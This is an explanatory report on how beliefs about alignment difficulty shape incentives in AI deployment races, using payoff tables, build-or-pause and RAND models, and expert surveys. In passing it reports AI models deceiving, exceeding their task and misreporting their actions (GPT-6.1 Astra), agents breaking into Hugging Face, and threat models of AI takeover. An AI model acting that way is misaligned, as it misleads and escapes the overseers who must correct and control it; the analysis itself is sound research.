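# How beliefs about alignment difficulty change incentives to deploy AI first

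## What a deployment race is and the game theory it needs

A deployment race is a contest in which companies or states each try to put an advanced AI system to use before their rivals do. Several leaders of the top AI companies think the technology could end very badly for everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, quotes a 2023 public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, and their companies have kept competing.

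A developer in such a race may believe that its own system and its rivals' systems are hard to make safe. That belief could lead it to delay deployment or to deploy sooner, and economists and policy researchers who have modelled the race disagree about which.

### Alignment, development and deployment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system may be very capable and still pursue something else. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a mild example. In September 2026, the company scrapped the model's planned October release because of poor results on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*,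 adds that it did not tell people about actions it had or had not taken.

The same case shows the difference between development and deployment. Developing a system means building and training it, while deploying it means putting it to use where its failure could harm people outside the developer. OpenAI had developed GPT-6.1 Astra but decided not to deploy it. Deployment can also be partial. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

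Models differ on whether the danger comes from developing a technology or from deploying it. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), assumes that it comes from development. One version of the model in their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), assumes instead that a firm's internal capabilities bring neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them after a delay. Cancelling a release removes the danger under the second assumption but comes too late under the first.

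### Why being first may pay

A first-mover advantage is whatever a competitor gains by being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the advantages of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

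The releases of November 2026 show the commercial form of the race. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's model for the hardest projects. Both models cost $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends in and $40 per million that the model returns (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI also compared its model with Fable 5.2 by name, reporting a score 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost on a test of multistep professional work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon the same week, according to FORSMILE's Japanese news round-up *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

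A lot of money depends on these dates. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and their commitments to pay for computing power at $895 billion and $750 billion, respectively. Parekh also reported that the two companies' best models were tied at 174 points. A lead that a rival can erase in eight days gives little first-mover advantage, and if every lead were that short, companies would have little reason to take large risks for one.

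Tan assumes that whoever reaches AGI first gains lasting military, political and economic dominance, and that the runner-up gets roughly nothing. Abraham and colleagues leave open how much better it is to come first. They even allow that coming second might be better, since a laggard can benefit from the leader's efforts. How much a competitor would give up to be first depends heavily on which of these views it holds.

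### When a failure reaches the rivals too

A car maker that sells a car with bad brakes pays for the recall and loses some customers to competitors. Most product failures are like this. Tan points out that in the standard economics of risky investment, a firm that fails loses at most what it invested in the project. A cautious rival has kept its own money and can learn from the mistake, so letting another firm go first has some value.

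A misaligned system might break that limit. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, computing power and money, so a system with the wrong goal and more ability than its overseers would have reason to gather these resources at human expense. This would harm the developer's competitors as well as the developer. Tan contrasts it with industrial accidents such as Chernobyl, whose damage was bounded. From here on, "shared catastrophe" means a disaster that one party's AI causes and that harms all competitors alike.

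In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, no firm ever earns anything again after a disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm's technology, however far behind the other firm is. A careful firm can therefore avoid causing a disaster but still suffer one caused by its rival.

This assumption describes the worst case, and much misalignment is less severe. OpenAI lost a release because of faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but its competitors were not harmed. Abraham and colleagues concede that one country might be able to shift the harm of unaligned AGI onto others. Incentives also depend on what a competitor counts as a loss. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about their profits, so a catastrophe that ends the world is no worse for them than one that ends only their industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain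 if they gave any weight to the wider losses.

### One table, two games

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. The table below uses Abraham and colleagues' structure for the race, with made-up numbers.

Two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. Holding back means finishing all precautions before deploying, while racing means skipping some of them to deploy sooner. Coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first and an expected payoff of 6. If only one races, it comes first three times in four, so its expected payoff is 8 and its rival's is 4. Racing also creates a risk of shared catastrophe. This example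 assumes that the risk lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 1 whenever at least one of them races. Each cell of the payoff table lists A's payoff first.

| Shared danger costs 1 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 5, although each would have had 6 if both had held back.

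This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it and added the story of two suspects questioned separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

Both developers racing is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If A alone switched to holding back, its payoff would drop from 5 to 3. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium here, because either developer could raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by racing instead. Each developer therefore has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it.

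Now let the shared danger cost 3 instead of 1, and leave everything else alone.

| Shared danger costs 3 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of 5. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 3 instead of 1. Neither player has a dominant strategy any longer. The table has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. (With these numbers, the game changes when the cost exceeds 2.) Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. More specifically, it is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will keep to the stag goes after the hare.

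The outcome of a stag hunt depends on what each player expects the other to do. In the second table, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Below that, the risk of getting 1 outweighs the chance of getting 6.

It is hard to tell which of the two games people are in from what they say. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But a player in the first table would also welcome a joint pause, since a payoff of 6 is better than 5 there too. To distinguish the two games, it would be more useful to ask what a company would do if it knew that its rival had stopped and that nobody would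 notice if it carried on.

### Preemption and common knowledge

The tables leave out timing. In a real race, each developer chooses when to deploy and can watch the other in the meantime. This makes preemption possible, where a developer acts early because it expects its rival to act first if it waits.

Suppose that two firms, A and B, would each deploy in January 2031, once testing is complete, if they had no rival. If A expects B to deploy then, A can take the first-mover advantage by deploying in December 2030. B can foresee this and plan for November, which gives A a reason to choose October. In the standard theory, the dates keep getting earlier until going first is so premature that it is worth no more than going second, even though neither firm wanted to deploy that early. But waiting also has value, which is large when a decision is irreversible and its result very uncertain. Tan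 cites a finding by the economist Helen Weeds that with enough uncertainty, this value can outweigh the incentive to go first, and both firms delay.

Two sides that both recognize the danger may still race if either doesn't know that the other recognizes it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose A and B have each privately estimated the loss from the shared danger at 3. Each would then hold back if the other did, as in the second table. But if A thinks B's estimate is still 1, A will expect B to race, because racing is dominant in the first table, and A's best reply is to race too. Even if A learns B's true estimate, A may still race if it suspects that B doesn't know A's.

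Doubt about the rival's good sense can have the same effect. In one part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would rather stop immediately if the other does too, but assigns some probability to its rival being one that will never stop. When that probability is high enough, both firms race until the disaster occurs in every equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues reach a compatible view with a simpler argument. In all the games they study, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to accelerate too, and they conclude that cooperation requires ways to share information and verify commitments.

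### Two opposed intuitions

So does the belief that alignment is hard for everyone make a competitor more willing to deploy first, or less?

One intuition is that a danger to everyone should deter even self-interested developers, because their own futures are at stake. Nuclear deterrence rests on the same idea. Tan describes the view that a large enough potential disaster should restrain the racers as widely held, but rejects it for the AI race.

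The opposite intuition is that the danger is no reason for a developer to wait if its rival will deploy anyway. If the rival's system fails, the developer suffers whether or not it waited, and if the system works, a developer that waited has lost the race. On this view, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether the developer deploys or waits, so only the prize should affect its decision.

The tables support both intuitions. The first fits the left-hand column, where the rival holds back and the larger loss from the danger turns A's gain of 1 from racing into a loss of 1. The second fits the right-hand column, where the rival races. There A gains 2 by racing rather than holding back in both tables, and would gain 2 however large the loss from the danger was.

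That last result depends on one racer being as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two were more dangerous. In the tables, the two developers are also equally likely to cause a disaster, though real competitors may not believe that about each other.

The published conclusions differ as much as the intuitions do. Abraham and colleagues find that a greater shared cost makes cooperation easier to sustain, while Tan finds that it widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

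## Say what "alignment is hard" means in measurable terms

A developer that calls alignment hard may mean that its system would be dangerous if deployed today, that safety research will take decades, or that taking full precautions would make it lose the race. It can hold any of these beliefs without the others. The table below gives each part of the belief a symbol and a value that developer A from the payoff tables might choose.

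| What A has a belief about | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that its system, deployed now, causes a shared catastrophe | p | 10% |
| How bad that catastrophe would be for A, in the same units as the prize for coming first | D | 30, if coming first is worth 10 |
| The price of safety, meaning the speed or performance that full precautions cost | k | Six months' delay |
| How much a year of research lowers p | r | 8 percentage points |
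| The gap between B's p and A's own | g | 0, if alignment is equally hard for both |
| The danger that a second deployment adds to the first | s | 9 percentage points |

### Why one "probability of doom" cannot predict behaviour

People in the field often express their view of the danger as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will respond.

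Most such estimates also cover the whole industry over some years, while p covers a single deployment. If companies made ten deployments in a year, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk for the year would be almost 10%. A developer could accept that yearly figure and still consider its next release fairly safe.

Developers who agree on the definition and all put p at 10% could still behave differently if they set D differently. A developer that sets D at 10 expects a loss of 1 from the danger, as in the first payoff table, and races whatever its rival does. If it sets D at 30, the expected loss is 3, as in the second table, and it would hold back if its rival did.

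How much safety precautions slow a developer down can make the same difference. In both tables, a developer that races alone comes first three times in four. If precautions slowed developers so little that a lone racer came first only 55% of the time, a developer facing a cautious rival in the first table would get 5.4 by racing and 6 by holding back. The prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, even with p and D unchanged.

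Suppose two developers both set D at 30. The first thinks a year of research would lower p from 10% to 2%, so waiting would cut its expected loss from 3 to 0.6. The second thinks p would still be 10% a year later. The second developer is more pessimistic about alignment, but it would gain nothing by waiting unless it is willing to give up the system altogether.

The tables also assume that s is zero, which fits two systems that would fail for the same reason. If they would fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19% when both developers race. With D at 30, a developer that joined a racing rival would then add 2.7 to its own expected loss but, in the second table, gain only 2, so it would hold back. The gap g can instead encourage racing, since a developer that thinks its own system is the safer one may see deploying first as a precaution.

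### What AI researchers expect

Survey answers depend heavily on how large a disaster the question describes. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a median 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progressed slowly. The median rose to 5% if AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Neither question was specific to misalignment. Forecasters most often expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

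Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about misalignment separately. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, and participants could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise. Those who rated misalignment gave it, on average, a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. That was 8 percentage points lower than their average estimate if nobody added any measures.

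Those 8 points are only a rough guide to what experts think affordable precautions can achieve, because the survey described the measures in a single sentence and the experts may have imagined quite different policies. "Catastrophe" here could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Since $100 billion is less than a seventh of what OpenAI has committed to pay for computing power, a catastrophe in this sense would not necessarily affect everyone.

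In the best-known survey, from 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered questions about extreme outcomes. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 10% for one and 5% for the others.

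The answer also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. When researchers described their worries in their own words for RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a likelier harm.

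### What developers and their advisers say

Surveys of researchers are only indirect evidence of what the people who decide on deployments believe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements from several of those people. Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization. Altman called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

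In 2023, Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for alignment but did not say how likely each was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now talks mostly about how developers can change the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes that careful developers can make the risk very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

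Amodei's view of r has changed too, which implies that the value of a year's delay depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls thinking that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

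A person can also think p is low today but will be high later. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but thought developers had not yet met the hard problems, such as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If alignment is like the steam engine, developers can fix faults as they appear. Hubinger thought an Apollo-sized effort was still very possible, but he warned that a race might not leave enough time for one, even with AI doing much of the research.

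Less than a year later, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this should not be treated as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That is some evidence that g is small, and it may also mean that s is small if the systems share the same faults.

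Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of its foundation, gives higher estimates than most. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview on 16 November 2026, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at around 10% (transcript in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By takeover he means that AI systems "call the shots" and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*, reporting on his lectures in Toronto). He put the chance over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

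The condition in that last estimate matters because Christiano thinks developers' choices change the odds. He told Patel that the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also thinks that holding back a very powerful system carries a risk, because there is a good chance that the system or the techniques behind it would leak or be stolen. So k depends partly on a developer's security, and it could be high even if the technical work of alignment needed few resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano advises companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now".

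### How China sees loss of control

Chinese officials are planning for the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024, an AI safety framework issued under China's cyberspace regulator warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control", and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. These details come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

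The language became stronger in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

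Beijing may also count different losses in D. In September, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the government dismissed American calls for a slowdown at the same time.

### What a developer thinks its rival believes

Let q be the probability that A gives to B holding back. In the second payoff table, A holds back only if q is at least two-thirds. Suppose A assumes that B will hold back if B also puts the loss from the shared danger at 3, and will race otherwise. If A is 80% sure that B puts the loss at 3, it expects 5 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it holds back. If A is only 50% sure, it expects 3.5 from holding back and 4 from racing, so it races, even though its own opinion about alignment is the same.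 At q = 50%, A would hold back only if it put the loss above 4.

Public warnings do not necessarily raise q, because a rival may not believe them. When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic, *The Straits Times* reported. A Chinese official who agreed with the newspaper would learn little about Anthropic's likely actions from Amodei's essays.

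Joint statements could help more. After meeting Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

Secrecy could make q harder to estimate. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A developer would then have less evidence about what its rivals have built and how worried they are.

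### Whether developers act on what they say

Developers have reasons to misstate their beliefs. A high estimate of alignment difficulty can support a call for rules that would also slow rivals, while a low one can reassure customers and investors. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's advantage).

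However, a developer may race even if it sincerely fears the danger, as one with a low q does in the second table. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also in the race, has given roughly this explanation. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has indicated that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would happen without him. But a developer with no fear of the danger could give the same explanation.

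Sacrifices that a developer makes alone are better evidence. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but this shows only that the company was willing to lose some weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Amodei writes in the second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also promises that the company would stop if safe AI seemed impossible, but an outsider could not tell whether it had kept that promise, because he gives no value of p at which it would stop.

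### Questions to put to a developer

An analyst who wants to predict what a developer will do could ask these questions instead of "How hard is alignment?"

- p: If you deployed this system today, what is the chance that it would cause a catastrophe that also harmed your rivals?
- D: How much would you lose in that catastrophe, compared with what you would gain by coming first?
- k: How many months, or how much performance, would full precautions cost you?
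- r: How much lower would p be after another year of safety research?
- g: Is your rival's system more dangerous than yours, and what is your evidence?
- s: If your rival had already deployed, how much danger would your own deployment add?
- q: How likely is your rival to hold back if you do?

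## Find how much danger makes mutual restraint stable

In the payoff tables above, the race changed from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the expected loss from the shared danger passed 2. Two published models replace those made-up numbers with formulas. An analyst can use them to calculate how large p must be before two rivals could both hold back without either gaining by racing instead.

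### The build-or-pause game

The simpler model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the philosophy lecturer Vaughn Papenhausen. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds, it always finishes the system, but with probability p it loses control of it and both players lose D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other player loses L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first system finished matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one.

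| Choices | A player's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 |
| The player builds, its rival pauses | (1 − p)W − pD |
| The player pauses, its rival builds | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| Both build | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

Papenhausen sets L equal to W, assuming that the winner takes all its gains from the loser. The payoff when both build is then −pD.

Mutual pausing is a Nash equilibrium if building alone is worth less than the 0 that pausing gives:

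(1 − p)W − pD < 0

Collecting the terms in p gives W < p(W + D), and therefore

p > W/(W + D)

If the catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At that level, a lone builder has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, so its expected gain is zero. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%.

Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, because a player still does better by building if its rival builds. The advantage of building in that case is (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. D drops out of the expression because the player would suffer the rival's catastrophe anyway.

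The threshold does not depend on L, so in this game a government's fear of a rival's victory, however strong, cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Papenhausen argues that the leaders of AI companies already think AI is dangerous enough to make cooperation with China possible, since Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. For someone who says 10%, the argument holds if D is at least 9 times W. At 25%, the top of Amodei's range, D only has to be 3 times W. But both men were estimating the danger in general, not the value of p for a single decision to build.

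### The RAND model

The earlier payoff tables used the structure of Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model, published by RAND. In it, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and they choose only how fast to go. The country that gets there first receives payoff A, and the other receives payoff B. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost c.

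When both go slowly, each has an even chance of coming first and expects (A + B)/2. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating alone stops being worthwhile when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25 (the numbers behind the earlier payoff tables, multiplied by ten), two slow countries expect 60 each, and a country that accelerates alone expects 80 − c. The game therefore changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at c = 20. If c is an expected loss, it equals D, the loss from a catastrophe, multiplied by the extra chance of catastrophe that haste creates. With D = 200, haste would have to add 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe to reach that threshold.

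The formula also shows how the game can change while the danger stays the same. If the countries agreed to share the benefits so that coming second was worth 60, the switch point would be c = 10. Less burdensome precautions would also lower the switch point, by raising x. In Papenhausen's game, a player that pauses while its rival builds has no chance of winning, which is like setting x to zero. With the RAND numbers, that would raise the switch point to c = 40.

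AGI may take years to arrive, so Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and if it doesn't, both countries collect ordinary returns on their AI investments. They can agree to go slowly until one of them speeds up, after which both race for good. The threat of a permanent race can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. It works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and going slowly together earns more in the meantime than racing together, because a country that breaks the agreement then has a lot of future income to lose.

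The threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. If AGI were certain to arrive in the current round, there would be no future income to lose and the single-round condition would apply again. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. In Root's model, the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do destabilizing "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. Root then adds accumulating existential and systemic risks and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. These risks include misuse and the spread of the technology as well as misalignment, so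 a state might have reason to cooperate even if it thought alignment was fairly easy.

### Why both may race when restraint is stable

Crossing the threshold does not remove the equilibrium in which both players race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms, racing can also remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as firms can develop the technology.

One standard way to compare the two equilibria is to find a player's better action when it thinks its rival is equally likely to choose either action. In a symmetric two-player game, the equilibrium that contains this better action is called risk-dominant. Papenhausen does not apply this test, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from the post's payoffs, with W = L = 1 and D = 9.

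Let q again be the probability that the rival holds back, which here means pausing. The player's two options are worth:

- pausing: −(1 − q)(1 − p + 9p)
- building: q(1 − p) − 9p

Pausing is at least as good when q is no less than (1 − p)/9p.

| Catastrophe probability p | Lowest q at which pausing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 2/11 (about 18%) | 50% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

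Pausing becomes risk-dominant only when p is above 2/11, nearly twice the level at which it becomes an equilibrium. At p = 15%, both players would be better off if both paused, but a player that has no idea what its rival will do should build. At p = 30%, a player should pause even if it thinks its rival will probably build.

The RAND example has a similar gap. A country there should go slowly only if q is at least 20/c, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium once c reaches 20 but is risk-dominant only above c = 40.

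A greater fear of losing means a player must be more confident that its rival will pause, although it doesn't change the threshold. If L is 3 instead of 1, mutual pausing is still an equilibrium when p is above 10%. But at p = 15%, a player needs to be 77% sure that its rival will pause, instead of 63%, and pausing becomes risk-dominant only when p is above 25%. A politician who makes a rival's victory sound worse can therefore make a pause harder to reach without changing anyone's view of alignment.

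Assuming even odds that the rival will pause is only a convention for a player with no information. Two governments with inspectors in each other's data centres could put q close to 100%, and might then both pause at p = 12%. Rivals that had just caught each other cheating might both build even at p = 50%.

### When a second system adds danger

Papenhausen's result depends on the assumption that the loser's system can do no harm. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares games with and without this assumption. Each player has a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Simple payoffs reproduce the paper's results. Pressing adds 1 to the presser's payoff, and the danger it creates subtracts r from each player's.

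If the dangers of the two presses add up, pressing is good for everyone at r = 1/4, but r = 3/4 produces a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, each player loses more from its own press than it gains, so neither should press, whatever the other does. If the second press adds no danger, r = 3/2 instead produces a stag hunt, because a player whose rival has pressed may as well press too.

The same change has a large effect on the build-or-pause game. If the two systems fail independently and either failure causes the catastrophe, then with W = L = 1 and D = 9, mutual pausing is still an equilibrium when p is above 10%. Once p passes L/D, or about 11%, a player should pause whatever its rival does. At p = 15%, for example, if its rival builds, a player loses 2.2 on average by pausing and 2.5 by building too. So the game is a stag hunt, with its problem of trust, only when p is between 10% and about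 11%.

Papenhausen accepts this point in a comment under the post and adds that the boundary depends on how likely the loser's misaligned system is to cause a catastrophe. If that system got the chance to cause one only half the time, pausing would become the best choice in every case at about 22%. So an analyst who thinks rival systems would fail in different ways should expect developers to be restrained much more strongly by the belief that alignment is hard. If the systems share the same faults, s is close to zero and the original result holds.

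### Unequal and numerous rivals

A player with a lead needs more assurance that its rival will pause. Suppose one player would win four times in five if both built, with the other numbers unchanged and no extra danger from a second system. Mutual pausing is still an equilibrium when p is above 10%. But at p = 15%, the stronger player needs to be 73% sure that its rival will pause, while the weaker one needs to be only 40% sure, because the stronger player gives up more by pausing if its rival builds.

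When p is below about 6%, the stronger player would prefer a race even to a joint pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. Better verification would not help, because the stronger player does not want the agreement.

Both models also have only two players, but a real pause might need many. If a developer had five rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of pausing, there would be a 59% chance that all five paused. If we treat the five as a single rival that builds if any of them does, 59% is too low for the developer to pause at p = 15%.

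### How leaders value the outcomes

Papenhausen considers it conservative to treat the catastrophe as 9 times as bad as winning is good, because the catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. A reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning more than this. A leader who expects to die of old age might think a safe superintelligence would let them live more or less forever. If they valued winning as much as they feared the catastrophe, the threshold would be 50%.

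Papenhausen replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension but that the heads of AI companies may well be. This could make a company's chief executive willing to accept a much larger p than the country's president would, even if they agreed about alignment. This motive is also hard for outsiders to check, because few executives would say in public that they were risking everyone's life to extend their own.

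The reader also doubted that losing would be so bad, because a winning rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers completely, and if it shared many of their values, most of those values would probably still shape the future. If L were 0, with W at 1 and D at 9, both players would prefer a race to a joint pause whenever p was below about 5%. The threshold for mutual pausing would stay at 10%.

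At the other extreme, if players treat extinction as infinitely bad, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so any danger at all makes a joint pause stable. But a player whose rival may build can't then compare pausing with building, because both have an infinite expected loss. To compare them, the player has to give D a finite value.

### Is it a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without estimating how likely a loss of control is. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and show that these assumptions make the race extremely dangerous.

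A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. And if the project worked, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

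In Papenhausen's terms, their argument implies that W is very small, because a state that wants only to survive gains little from domination. The threshold W/(W + D) is then close to zero. But such a state also sees being at a rival's mercy as a disaster, so L is as large as D, and the state needs a lot of trust before it will pause.

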